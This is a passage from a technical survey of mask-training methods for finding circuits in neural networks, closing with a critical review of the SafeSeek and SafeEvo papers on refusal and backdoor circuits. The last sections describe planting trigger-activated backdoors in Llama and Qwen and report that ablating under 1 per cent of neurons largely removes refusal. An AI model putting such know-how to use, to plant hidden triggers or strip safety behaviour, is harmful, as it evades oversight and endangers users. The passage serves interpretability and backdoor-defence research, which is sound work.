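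The sum has to be redone after every change. Suppose components C and D can replace each other, so that dropping either one adds 0.002 but dropping both adds 0.050. Training drops one of them to save 0.010. Dropping the other would then add 0.048, so it stays on. Which one stays on may depend on small differences between them or on chance.

Li and Janson also increase the penalty on a connection by up to 50% if few of the other connections at either end are in the circuit. Their circuits therefore tend to pass through fewer components. They argue that this would make it easier to combine many circuits into an account of a whole model, but note that researchers don't agree on which circuit shape is easier to understand.

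A fixed λ makes the size of the final circuit hard to predict. Edge Pruning lets the researcher aim for a size instead, with a penalty that adjusts itself:

penalty = λ₁ · (t − s) + λ₂ · (t − s)²

Here, s is the share of connections currently switched off and t is the target share. In this Lagrangian method, training adjusts the gates to lower the loss, but adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to raise it. While too few connections are off, t − s is positive and λ₁ grows, which steadily increases the penalty on open gates. If training overshoots the target, t − s becomes negative and λ₁ falls.

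The target fraction of connections to switch off starts at zero and rises steadily, over the first 2,500 of 3,000 training steps in the GPT-2 experiments. The model therefore loses its connections gradually, and the remaining gates have time to adjust. Runs usually finish slightly below the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues advise setting the final target above 1, even though the actual fraction cannot exceed 1. For CodeLlama-13B, they set it to 1.2.

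De Cao and colleagues had used the same technique to limit how far the masked model's output could stray from the original, closing as many gates as that limit allowed. Training therefore determined the size of the circuit, whereas in Edge Pruning the researcher sets a target size and training determines how closely the output matches the original.

### Why an on/off choice blocks gradients

Each gate in the finished mask must be exactly 0 or 1. Suppose each gate has a trainable number and opens when that number is above zero. Moving the number from 0.40 to 0.41 changes nothing, because the gate is open either way. The gradient is zero, so gradient descent leaves the number unchanged. The count of open gates has the same problem, since it changes only when a gate opens or closes.

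Li and Janson warn that if the gates are trained as ordinary numbers between 0 and 1 and rounded only at the end, many will settle at whatever intermediate value makes the model perform best. With a gate at 0.4, it is unclear whether the component belongs in the circuit, and the model may work only with that exact mixture.

Another option, REINFORCE, tries random on/off settings and makes the successful ones more likely. De Cao and colleagues tested it on a small classifier of film reviews, for which they could find the best masks by exhaustive search. REINFORCE's masks matched the best ones less closely than those from a method with gradual gates (F1 scores of 74 and 81 respectively, where 100 is a perfect match). Most researchers now use one of three other solutions.

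### The hard concrete gate

A hard concrete gate is random during training. Each gate has one trainable number, log α, which determines how often the gate is open, and each training step draws a new value for the gate. In Edge Pruning, the draw has four steps:

1. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = σ( ⅔ · log(u / (1 − u)) + log α ), where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
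3. Stretch the result so that it runs from −0.1 to 1.1, by computing 1.2 · s − 0.1.
4. Cut off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1, so that negative values become 0 and values above 1 become 1.

The factor ⅔, called the temperature, controls how much the random draw matters. A sigmoid alone would never produce values of exactly 0 or 1, but the stretching and cutting make them common.

| log α | u | s | After stretching | Gate |
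|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.970 | 1.064 | 1 |
| −3 | 0.5 | 0.047 | −0.043 | 0 |

A draw strictly between 0 and 1 provides a gradient for log α through the model's output. A draw clipped to 0 or 1 provides none, but over many training steps a gate usually gets enough unclipped draws to be trained.

Random gates also solve the problem of counting open gates. The count changes in jumps, but the probability that a gate is open changes smoothly with log α. With Edge Pruning's settings, this probability is σ(1.5 · (log α + log 11)), which is 99.9 per cent when log α is 2 and 29 per cent when log α is −3. The sum of these probabilities over all gates is the expected number of open gates, which gradient descent can reduce.

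The formula varies between papers. According to *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the original version applies the temperature to both log α and the random part. With a factor of ⅔, log α = 2 and u = 0.5, that version gives a gate of 0.850 instead of 0.957. Settings copied from one implementation may therefore behave differently in another.

After training, researchers drop the randomness. *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models* (2024) uses hard concrete gates to find neurons that store personal information. It computes each final gate from σ(log α) alone, with the same stretching and cutting. For log α = 2, this again gives 0.957, which rounds to 1.

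### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator rounds every gate to 0 or 1 when the model runs, but ignores the rounding when calculating gradients. In *SafeSeek*, a sigmoid turns each trainable number into a value between 0 and 1, and the method then rounds that value. The true gradient of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so the method treats it as 1.

Suppose a gate's value before rounding is 0.6 and rounding at 0.5 makes it 1. If the gradient indicates that a lower gate would reduce the loss, training lowers the value to 0.58, then 0.56 and so on. The model runs as before until the value drops below 0.5, when the gate rounds to 0 and the component switches off.

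Gao and colleagues use a closely related method. Each gate opens when a trainable number is above zero, and they compute the gradient as if the jump at zero were a smooth sigmoid curve. Since a sigmoid is steepest at its midpoint, the gates closest to switching receive the largest adjustments.

With either version, the model runs only with gates that are fully open or fully closed, so the trained mask can't depend on half-open ones. The drawback is that the gradients are systematically wrong, because they describe a smooth function that the model never computes. The method can still work well. Gao and colleagues also tried hard concrete gates for finding circuits, but these did not beat their own approach. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) likewise trains gates on connections with a straight-through estimator, though its closed gates output zero.

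### Uniform gradient sampling

Li and Janson start from how much the loss changes when a connection goes from fully off to fully on, which is the quantity needed for training. The gradient at a single gate value can miss this change where the effect levels off. Integrated gradients solves this problem by averaging the gradient over several points.

Uniform gradient sampling instead draws a random gate value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and uses the gradient there. The result from a single draw may be far off, but the average over many draws gives the correct change.

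Uniform gradient sampling gives random intermediate values to only some of the gates at a time, because doing so for all of them at once would run the model in a half-ablated state unlike any real circuit. Each gate has an estimated probability θ of belonging to the circuit. It takes a random intermediate value with probability θ(1 − θ) and is otherwise fully on or fully off. At θ = 0.5, the most uncertain case, a gate takes an intermediate value in 25 per cent of draws and is fully on or fully off in 37.5 per cent each. At θ = 0.99, it takes an intermediate value in only about 1 per cent of draws. As training moves each θ towards 0 or 1, the model runs increasingly like the final circuit.

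On the name-completion task, this method found a circuit of 385 connections with a divergence of 0.220. The smallest circuit from ACDC with a similar divergence had about twice as many connections. Li and Janson also propose that hard concrete gates work mainly because training with them takes gradients at many partly open settings, which makes the gates a rough version of uniform gradient sampling.

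### Rounding the gates

When training ends, the researcher rounds any gates still between 0 and 1 to one or the other and tests the resulting circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues choose the rounding cut-off so that the share of gates left on equals the average gate value. If the gates average 0.03, the top 3 per cent stay on. The cut-off usually falls between 0.2 and 0.8, and a researcher who wants a circuit of an exact size can move it.

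Faithfulness must be measured with the rounded mask, because rounding leaves no gates partly open. Bhaskar and colleagues also measured faithfulness on examples not used in training. Earlier studies had usually found and tested circuits on the same examples, which can hide overfitting.

### How the method developed

Mask training began as a way to make networks smaller. Louizos, Welling and Kingma introduced hard concrete gates in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization* (2017), where L₀ means the number of nonzero values. They trained a network's weights and gates together so the finished network would need fewer weights and could run faster.

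De Cao and colleagues applied the gates to models that had already been trained. Their method, DiffMask, masked input words or internal activations to find which ones a model needed for its answer. They worried that searching for the smallest sufficient input would introduce a form of hindsight bias. If a model must determine whether a list contains more 8s than 1s, such a search may keep only a single 8 because that is enough to produce the same answer, even though the model counted all the 8s and 1s. DiffMask therefore uses a small extra network to predict the gates from the model's own activations, rather than choosing them freely for each input. It can then discard a word only if those activations already indicate that the word is unnecessary.

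In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) dropped the extra network and trained one mask for a whole task. Researchers often test what a model has learned by training a small classifier, called a probe, on its activations, but the probe may learn the task by itself. In subnetwork probing, they instead train a mask that switches off weights or neurons, and test whether the rest of the model, with a simple output layer, can do the task. This method scored 87 per cent at identifying grammatical links between words, compared with 77 per cent for an ordinary probe. Cao and colleagues also ran it on models with random weights to see how much the mask could learn by itself.

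In 2023, the ACDC paper tested this kind of mask on whole components, and the mask did worse than ACDC's search. Bhaskar and colleagues instead put gates on the connections between components and used counterfactual activations as the replacement values.

Desiderata-based masking, which Davies and colleagues used in 2023, aims to find the part of a model that holds one particular piece of information. As Mueller and colleagues describe it, the researcher writes down the steps the model might follow, then trains the mask so that swapping the chosen activations changes the answer as those steps predict. For example, 17 + 25 requires carrying a one, and 30 + 47 does not. If the mask has found where the model stores the carry, copying those activations from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. A similar test for refusal would copy only the activations thought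 to mark a request as harmful into a harmless request, and check whether the model then refuses it while still describing its subject correctly.

Work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly changed which components are masked and the loss used to train the mask. Gao and colleagues put gates on single neurons and on the individual numbers that each block reads from or adds to the residual stream. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) trains gates at several levels of detail.

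The most important change to the loss adds a test of how the model performs without the circuit. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies DiscoGP to speech models. Like Edge Pruning, DiscoGP rewards circuits that are small and reproduce the model's output, but it also penalises a circuit if the rest of the model still does well when the circuit is switched off. Where either of two heads can set off a refusal, this penalises a circuit that leaves one out, because the rest of the model would still refuse.

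### Where training goes wrong

The penalty on open gates is hard to set. Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning on a tiny transformer built to reverse lists, whose true circuit they knew, and found it easy to set the penalty too high or too low. They solved the problem by training for 6,000 steps, compared with 720 for another tiny model. Cao and colleagues leave the penalty at zero for the first quarter of training, then raise it gradually. Gao and colleagues found their settings so hard to choose by hand that they automated the search, using 256 training runs for each combination of model and task. The early runs in a search generally gave poor circuits, and the later runs gave much better ones. A bad mask may therefore result from bad settings, even if the behaviour has a small circuit.

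Training can also leave gates neither clearly on nor clearly off. When Li and Janson trained hard concrete gates on connections, many of the trainable numbers were still near zero after 10,000 batches of examples. With uniform gradient sampling, all but a handful of gates were clearly on or off. Including or excluding the unsettled connections made little difference to the loss, so a researcher who only wants a faithful circuit can ignore them. They matter more to someone who wants a list of the components involved, because the rounding rule determines which of them are listed.

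Rounding causes problems even when gates are fully open or closed throughout training. After training, Gao and colleagues search for the number of components that reaches their target accuracy, and this number sometimes differs greatly from the one at the end of training. The finished circuits' probabilities were also often badly scaled, so the team adjusted the logits before scoring. They say it is unclear whether this adjustment is justified in general.

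Two successful training runs on the same task can give different masks. For each of three tasks, Bhaskar and colleagues trained masks from 12 random starting points. The resulting circuits for a given task were almost equal in size and faithfulness, but any two typically shared only 50 to 70 per cent of the connections found in either.

Memory limits how large a model a mask can be trained on. In GPT-2 small, the ordinary residual stream holds one list of 768 numbers for each token. With gates on connections, the last step has to combine 157 such lists, and training also needs the counterfactual outputs. Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B took 32 H100 processors, even with one example at a time. Mueller and colleagues ran uniform gradient sampling on GPT-2 small and on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but it needed too much memory for their models with 2 and 8 billion. They also gave up training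 the constants for optimal ablation together with the mask and computed them beforehand. Many of the chat models in refusal research have several billion parameters, so a researcher may have to put gates on whole heads or neurons instead of connections, because heads and neurons can share an ordinary residual stream.

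## Masks over parameters

Edge Pruning and similar methods put gates on activations. Gates can also go on parameters, the numbers the model learned in training. Nearly all parameters are weights, which set how strongly one number inside the model affects another.

Closing the gate on a weight sets that weight to zero. A weight has the same value on every input, so there is no counterfactual value to replace it with, and the researcher doesn't need prompts that match token for token.

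Weight masks need far more gates than masks over connections. Llama-2-7B-chat has roughly 4,400 weights for every connection. Each gate has its own trainable number, so training a weight mask takes about as much memory as fine-tuning the whole model. However, the masked model can use an ordinary residual stream, without the separate sums that gates on connections require.

The finished mask defines a subnetwork, a model of the same shape in which most weights are zero. This subnetwork can run by itself, whereas a mask trained with counterfactual ablation needs the rest of the model to supply replacement values.

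A weight mask is also the same at every token and for every input. Suppose a model refuses weapons requests with one group of weights and fraud requests with another. A mask trained on both kinds of request would keep both groups, but it would not show which group the model uses for each kind.

### One gate per weight

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, put gates on weights rather than neurons because a neuron may do little more than relay signals. Two computations can pass through the same neuron using different weights, and a mask over neurons would make them wrongly appear to share machinery.

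They trained small networks on a task, froze the weights, and then trained a mask on part of the task. Each gate in the mask started with a 90 per cent chance of being open. The network always ran with gates of exactly 0 or 1, because a gate that could take any value might rescale a weight and change what the network computes.

One network learned to add or multiply two numbers and output the last two digits of the result, with an extra input that specified the operation. The multiplication mask kept 3.8 times as many weights as the addition mask. When the researchers applied one operation's mask to a simple feedforward network and set the input to the other operation, the network still tended to perform the operation the mask had been fitted to.

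A feedforward network trained to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum, learned addition twice, although it could have used the same weights for both. With the mask for a + b applied, the network always got that sum right but got c + d right only 1 per cent of the time, which is chance level. The researchers then inverted the mask, switching off the weights it had kept and restoring all the others. Accuracy fell to 20 per cent on a + b and rose to 94 per cent on c + d.

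Csordás and colleagues concluded that weight sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. If the same is true of chat models, requests in different formats might trigger refusal through different weights, and a mask trained on one format would miss the weights used for the others. This risk seems real, because Tan's eight heads mattered only when the harmful word came at the end of the prompt.

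### Masking weights and connections together

A weight mask can keep very few weights and still leave almost all of a model's components and connections in place. In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) trained a mask on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. The masked model kept only 1.87 per cent of the weights and chose the right name 98.4 per cent of the time. Those weights were spread across 93.6 per cent of the model's components, and all the connections between components remained.

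Their method, DiscoGP, trains gates on weights and connections together. On the same task it kept 1.79 per cent of the weights and 2.03 per cent of the connections, and always chose the right name. Its loss has three terms:

total loss = L_match + λ_c · L_rest + λ_s · (share kept)

L_match is low when the masked model gives a high probability to the full model's top answer. Edge Pruning compares the probabilities of all answers, but DiscoGP uses only the probability of this one.

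L_rest comes from running the model with the mask inverted. It is lowest when the rest of the model gives all K possible answers the same probability:

L_rest = −(1/K) · Σₖ log p_rest(yₖ)

Suppose there are two possible answers, refusing and complying. If the rest of the model still refuses with a probability of 0.9, the term is −½ · (log 0.9 + log 0.1) = 1.204. If it gives each answer a probability of 0.5, the term falls to its minimum, 0.693. If it complies with a probability of 0.9, the term is 1.204 again. The term therefore suits refusal poorly, because a model that has lost its refusal mechanism would probably comply, and the term penalises compliance as much as continued refusal.

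In GPT-2 small, inverting the mask for name completion reduced accuracy to 49.2 per cent, about the same as guessing between two names. On a grammar task with a choice between words such as "themselves" and "herself", accuracy fell to 26.0 per cent, so the rest of the model was favouring the wrong word rather than choosing at random.

DiscoGP replaces the output of a closed connection with zero. Heimersheim and Nanda warn against zeros, but Yu and colleagues argue that other replacement values leave too much information in place. For name completion, they compared what each connection carried on the original and counterfactual prompts. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, was 0.996, compared with 0.597 for an unrelated sentence.

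An ablated connection can therefore pass on almost the same activation as before. But it may not pass on the answer, because the small difference could be what distinguishes one name from the other.

Yu and colleagues also compared the masks for two similar grammar tasks. In one, a pronoun must match the number of an earlier noun, and in the other, its gender. Of the connections kept for at least one task, 18.3 per cent were kept for both, but for weights the figure was 0.9 per cent. They suggest that connections guide the procedure while weights store the information it needs. Testing this would require a comparison with two masks trained on the same task, since those might also share few weights. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* avoids the question by using only DiscoGP's gates on connections, which are easier to analyse mathematically.

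### DiscoGP on speech models

In September 2026, *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* applied DiscoGP to HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, two models that turn recorded speech into activations. Neither model outputs vowel or keyword labels by itself, so the researchers added a one-layer classifier.

They compared the masked models with the full models, with the same kind of classifier attached to both. As a control, they trained masks on networks with random weights.

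| Model and task | Weights kept | Connections kept | Accuracy with mask | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with mask on random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, vowels | 7.6% | 3.3% | 89.2% | 79.8% | 77.3% |
| HuBERT, consonants | 6.5% | 7.0% | 79.4% | 78.2% | 57.4% |
| HuBERT, keywords | 5.0% | 3.1% | 91.4% | 97.8% | 79.7% |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, vowels | 3.1% | 0.6% | 85.6% | 55.3% | 74.3% |
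| Wav2Vec 2.0, fake speech | 1.4% | 1.3% | 88.7% | 92.0% | 89.0% |

Masks on the trained models usually did much better than masks on random weights, so they were using something the models had learned. The two did equally well, however, at detecting fake speech with Wav2Vec 2.0.

The vowel results for Wav2Vec 2.0 are harder to interpret as the discovery of an existing circuit, because choosing which weights to keep is evidently a powerful form of training. The masked model scored 30 percentage points higher than the full model, and even a masked model with random weights scored 19 points higher.

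In a further test, the researchers replaced the trained classifier with a fixed random one, and HuBERT's masked accuracy on vowels barely changed, at 88.0 per cent. They take this as evidence that the circuit is in the speech model and doesn't depend on the classifier. But HuBERT never learned to map vowels to a random classifier's outputs, so the mask must have created at least that part of the behaviour.

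The gates on connections took so much memory that HuBERT would not fit on a 24-gigabyte processor. To use fewer gates, the researchers let attention heads read only from the current and previous layers. This limit lowered HuBERT's accuracy on vowels from 89.2 to 84.5 per cent but raised Wav2Vec 2.0's from 85.6 to 90.0 per cent. Applying it to MLP blocks did far more damage, reducing HuBERT's accuracy on consonants to 8.3 per cent.

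### Splitting a weight matrix into subcomponents

Single weights may be poor units for an explanation, since one computation can be spread over thousands of them and one weight can take part in many computations. Parameter decomposition looks for better units. It rewrites each weight matrix, a table of weights that turns one list of numbers into another, as a sum of simpler matrices called subcomponents:

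W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent consists of two lists of numbers, U and V. It multiplies the incoming activation by V entry by entry, sums the results, and outputs U multiplied by that sum. If V is (1, −1), U is (2, 0) and the activation is (3, 1), the sum is 3 − 1 = 2 and the output is (4, 0). The subcomponent therefore responds to one input pattern and produces one output pattern, although it may involve every weight in the matrix.

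*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) trains the subcomponents together with a causal importance function. For each input, this function predicts a number g between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent. A value of 0 means the subcomponent can be ablated by any amount without changing the output, and a value of 1 means it can't be ablated at all.

The method doesn't use g itself as the gate. It draws a random number r between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and sets the gate to

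m = g + (1 − g) · r

The gate can therefore fall anywhere between the causal importance and 1. One draw for a matrix with three subcomponents might look like this:

| Subcomponent | Importance g | Possible gate values | Random number r | Gate m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The model then runs with A + 0.7B + 0.2C in place of the original matrix, and the loss measures how much its output has changed. The next training step draws new gates. On a different input, the importances might be 0, 0 and 1, so this method has no single mask for all inputs.

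The random draws make it harder to dismiss a subcomponent as unimportant. Suppose B adds 5 to a logit and C subtracts 5. Switching both off changes nothing, so an ordinary mask could leave them both out. With random draws, if both had an importance of 0, they could get gates of 0.7 and 0.2, which would add 3.5 − 1 = 2.5 to the logit. Training would have to raise their importance to prevent such errors.

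The rule can still miss backup components. If components A and B can each trigger a refusal alone, keeping A fully on preserves the refusal whatever happens to B, so B can have an importance of 0. DiscoGP's test of the inverted mask would expose the omission.

Two other terms in the loss keep the sum of the subcomponents close to the original matrix and penalise high importances. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested the method on toy models whose mechanisms they already knew, and it recovered those mechanisms, including in two models that an earlier method could not properly decompose. Each component in the earlier method also took as much memory as the whole model.

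### Decomposing a whole language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on general text. They split 24 of its weight matrices into subcomponents, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to and from activations. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and on average 205 of them had an importance above zero at each token.

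Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), keeps the rule for drawing gates. A few random draws are unlikely to include the most damaging combination of gates, so VPD also adjusts r by gradient ascent to make the output as wrong as possible. The gates must still stay between g and 1.

When testing the decomposition, the researchers make the adversary use the same values of r for a whole batch of texts, so that it has to find faults that recur. The test would be too strict if the adversary could choose r separately for each text. Hundreds of unused subcomponents may each add a little noise that normally cancels out, and the adversary could keep only the noise that pushes in one direction.

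The decomposition reproduces the model only roughly. The original model's prediction error was 2.71. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero raised the error to 2.94, which the original model had reached after 11.8 per cent of its training. With random gates, the error was 2.84, which the original model had reached after 26.9 per cent.

Adversarial gates did more harm. The divergence from the original model's output was 0.83 after 20 steps of adjustment and 25.3 after 160, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents still have a very large effect. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the decomposition is less robust than they would like, though they don't know how much robustness is enough.

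The subcomponents often span several of the usual parts of a transformer, such as attention heads. In one layer, a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent together made several heads attend to the previous token. Ablating the query subcomponent greatly reduced this attention, while ablating most others had little effect. A mask with one gate per head could not isolate such a computation, because each gate keeps or removes everything its head does.

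The researchers also froze the subcomponents and trained new importances for a single prediction, which is close to training an ordinary mask. On "The princess lost her crown", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". When they used the importances directly as gates, training kept only six subcomponents, and the probability rose to 0.895. But the probability fell below 0.0005 when an adversary could partly restore the removed subcomponents.

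Training with random and adversarial gates kept 150 subcomponents instead. The probability was then 1.000 with the rest off and 0.443 under attack. The six subcomponents are enough to produce the answer but don't include those that suppress competing answers. Bushnaq and colleagues expect most masks trained without an adversary to have the same weakness.

They also used the decomposition to edit the model, changing what one subcomponent writes so that the model completed most emoticons as surprised faces. However, conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects. They also say they picked this behaviour because a few subcomponents seemed to be devoted to it.

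The method takes a lot of compute for such a small model. Judging by its published dimensions, the network that predicts the importances has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it analyses. Training ran for 400,000 steps and used about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the original model's training. The researchers leave scaling to larger models for future work.

Repeated runs also gave different subcomponents. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched each one to its closest counterpart in another run, the average similarity was 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match. Untrained subcomponents scored 0.01. They suggest that many decompositions may be equally valid, which would make it harder to compare two versions of a model by decomposing each separately.

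### Models trained with few connections

Parameter decomposition is a method for finding simple units in a model that was not trained to have them. Gao and colleagues instead trained transformers from scratch with most of the weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then froze the weights and trained their masks.

The zero weights are permanent and apply to every task, while the mask picks out the parts of the model needed for one task. The remaining circuit often has so few connections that a person can follow it from neuron to neuron. In the task about sets and strings, for example, a researcher can trace how information about the variable's type reaches the final prediction.

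For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits easier to understand but the model worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and current chat models have billions.

A circuit found in a sparse model is also not direct evidence of how an existing chat model works, since the chat model may do the same task differently. Gao and colleagues report early attempts to link sparse models to ordinary ones, but the sparse-model approach mainly suits models that a researcher can train from scratch.

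### Chat models and refusal

None of these studies looked at refusal. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a base model, which has had no training to refuse. The speech researchers also ran DiscoGP on a chat version of Llama with about a billion parameters, but only for grammar, name completion and factual questions.

Researchers could decompose a chat model to check whether requests about weapons and fraud use the same subcomponents, which a fixed mask can't show. They wouldn't need to train a separate mask for each topic, because a subcomponent's causal importance varies with the input. So far, researchers studying refusal have used simpler masks, such as SafeSeek's, which can gate units of different sizes.

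## Masks trained on refusal and on planted backdoors

In March 2026, *SafeSeek* applied mask training to chat models' refusal of harmful requests and to their response to a planted backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, added by fine-tuning, that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Backdoors suit this kind of test because the researchers plant them and keep the original model, so they know how the model should behave once the backdoor is gone.

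SafeSeek planted three backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, each by fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, a tenth of which contained the trigger. The first made the model give a fixed refusal whenever a prompt opened with a nonsense phrase. The second made it produce harmful content when a short string of letters appeared, and the third made it misclassify news stories rewritten as poetry.

For each behaviour, they trained masks on 100 examples for 100 epochs (passes through the examples), using the straight-through estimator. A closed gate outputs zero. For the backdoors, they put gates on neurons, defined broadly as every number that a weight matrix outputs, in both attention heads and MLP blocks.

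### Training two masks together

SafeSeek trains two masks on the same model at the same time. For a backdoor, the backdoor mask should keep a small circuit that produces the planted response, and the clean mask should keep nearly everything else. Each mask has its own loss:

L_clean = ℓ(clean(x), full(x)) + ℓ(clean(x*), full(x))

L_backdoor = ℓ(backdoor(x*), y) − ℓ(backdoor(x), full(x))

Here x is an ordinary prompt, x* is the same prompt with the trigger added, and y is the planted response. "Clean" and "backdoor" refer to the model with the mask of that name applied, and "full" refers to the model with no mask. The function ℓ measures how far an output is from the target, averaged over the examples.

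The clean mask therefore has to give the model's normal answer whether or not the trigger is present. The backdoor mask has to give the planted response when the trigger is present. The other term in its training objective has a minus sign, so training also rewards it for answering ordinary prompts differently from the full model, even if the answers are nonsense.

A third loss controls the size of the masks and how much they overlap. For a neuron with gate c in the clean mask and gate b in the backdoor mask, it adds

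c · b + 0.5 · (1 − c) + 5 · b

| Clean mask | Backdoor mask | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| On | Off | 0 |
| Off | Off | 0.5 |
| Off | On | 5.5 |
| On | On | 6 |

Most neurons should end up on in the clean mask and off in the backdoor mask, which adds no penalty. But if a neuron has to be on in the backdoor mask, keeping it on in the clean mask as well adds only 0.5 to the penalty. The penalty therefore does little to discourage the two masks from sharing neurons.

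### Results on the backdoors

For the planted refusal in Llama, the clean mask switched off 0.42 per cent of neurons. On a dataset used neither to plant the backdoor nor to train the mask, the attack success rate fell from 100 to 0.4 per cent. The table gives the results on new data for all three backdoors and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model and backdoor | Neurons off | Attack success before | Attack success after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
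|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, refusal | 0.42% | 100% | 0.4% | 68.8 | 67.2 |
| Llama, harmful content | 0.13% | 96.1% | 5.5% | 69.4 | 67.9 |
| Llama, wrong label | 0.14% | 100% | 30.1% | 69.7 | 66.4 |
| Qwen, refusal | 0.18% | 99.6% | 5.5% | 75.5 | 75.7 |
| Qwen, harmful content | 0.13% | 89.5% | 6.3% | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| Qwen, wrong label | 0.08% | 100% | 6.6% | 77.2 | 76.3 |

A low attack success rate proves little by itself, because a network that produces only nonsense never gives the planted response. In one of the team's comparison runs, training without the straight-through estimator produced a model with an attack success rate of 0 per cent, but that model could not solve a single school mathematics problem. It scored 25.9 on MMLU, where guessing gives 25.

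The main results don't have this problem, since the MMLU scores barely changed. The masked Llama model also answered prompts containing the trigger much as the original model did before the backdoor was planted. Masking raised the overlap between its wording and the normal answers from 3.5 to 45.5 per cent, compared with 44.9 per cent for the original model.

The backdoor mask for the planted refusal in Llama kept 1.7 per cent of neurons. When run alone, this circuit gave the planted refusal on every prompt with the trigger and on almost none without it. A broken network could not respond so selectively, so this is good evidence that the circuit is sufficient for the backdoor.

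Almost all of the backdoor circuit lies inside the clean mask, because the circuit is 1.7 per cent of all neurons and the overlap between the two masks is 1.70 per cent. The team also concludes from the small overlap that the circuit is largely separate from the neurons the model uses for ordinary work, but the overlap cannot be larger than the circuit itself. The clean mask switched off 0.42 per cent of all neurons, and at most about an eighth of these can belong to the circuit. The neurons that reproduce the backdoor are thus mostly different from those whose removal stops it. Perhaps the circuit relies on general machinery for writing text, while the removed neurons pass on the signal that the trigger is present, but the team did not test this.

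### Results on refusal

For refusal, the team put gates on whole attention heads and on MLP neurons, and again trained one mask for a small circuit and another for the rest of the model. To test whether the components left out of the larger mask were necessary, they ran Llama without them, removing 3.03 per cent of heads and 0.79 per cent of neurons. Attack success, here the rate of harmful answers, rose from 0.8 to 96.9 per cent on prompts from the dataset used in training. It rose from 7.9 to 81.5 per cent on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents. The MMLU score fell by 5.5 points.

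Llama Guard 3 classified the answers and would have labelled nonsense as safe, so a broken network cannot explain this result. The removed components were evidently necessary for most of these refusals.

The evidence that the small circuit is sufficient is much weaker. In Llama, it contained 0.32 per cent of heads and 1.38 per cent of neurons. When the team ran it alone, attack success was 0 per cent on both sets of prompts, which they describe as a near-perfect refusal rate. But they measured only whether the answers were harmful. A model with more than 98 per cent of its heads and neurons outputting zero may write nonsense, which would also score 0 per cent. They could have checked by counting refusals and by testing whether the circuit also refused harmless prompts. They did make the equivalent check for the planted refusal, by running the circuit on prompts without the trigger.

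The removed components and the small circuit are different sets, although the paper treats them as one circuit. The team removed 3.03 per cent of heads, but the circuit contains only 0.32 per cent, so at most about a tenth of the removed heads can be in the circuit. The circuit contains more neurons than the team removed, so even if every removed neuron belonged to it, more than two fifths of its neurons were still on when the model stopped refusing.

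The choice of unit also affected the results. When only heads had gates, the mask removed 8.89 per cent of them, but attack success reached only about 60 per cent and MMLU fell by 10.4 points. When only neurons had gates, counting attention outputs as neurons, the mask removed 0.32 per cent. Attack success then reached 96 per cent on both sets of prompts, and MMLU fell by 5.5 points. An attention head probably has several functions, so switching off a whole head to stop one of them disrupts the others. Heads also did worse for the planted refusal, where removing 3.61 per cent of them left attack success at 14.4 per cent on new data.

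### Controls and repeated runs

SafeSeek does not compare its masks with random masks of the same size, so it's hard to know how much removing a random 0.79 per cent of neurons would reduce refusal. It also does not repeat the training from different starting points. Its appendix gives the formulas for several attribution scores but no results from them.

*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) supplies some of these controls. It has the same first author as SafeSeek and uses a similar method on the base models Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and on a chat version of Mistral-7B. The team trained a single mask on MLP neurons and inverted it to get the rest of the model, so the components they removed were exactly those in the circuit.

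On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the base Llama model already refused 55 per cent and the base Qwen model 61 per cent. The researchers compared ablating the circuit, which contained under 1 per cent of the neurons, with ablating one random set of neurons. They drew the same number of random neurons from each weight matrix.

| Model | Attack success, full model | Circuit ablated | Random neurons ablated |
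|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48.4% | 91.2% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.7% | 88.7% | 64.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.1% | 88.1% | 35.2% |

In Llama and Mistral, the choice of neurons clearly mattered. In Qwen, ablating the random set of neurons accounted for more than half of the rise, so some of the effect came from general damage to the model. A single random set also doesn't show how much the results vary from one random set to another.

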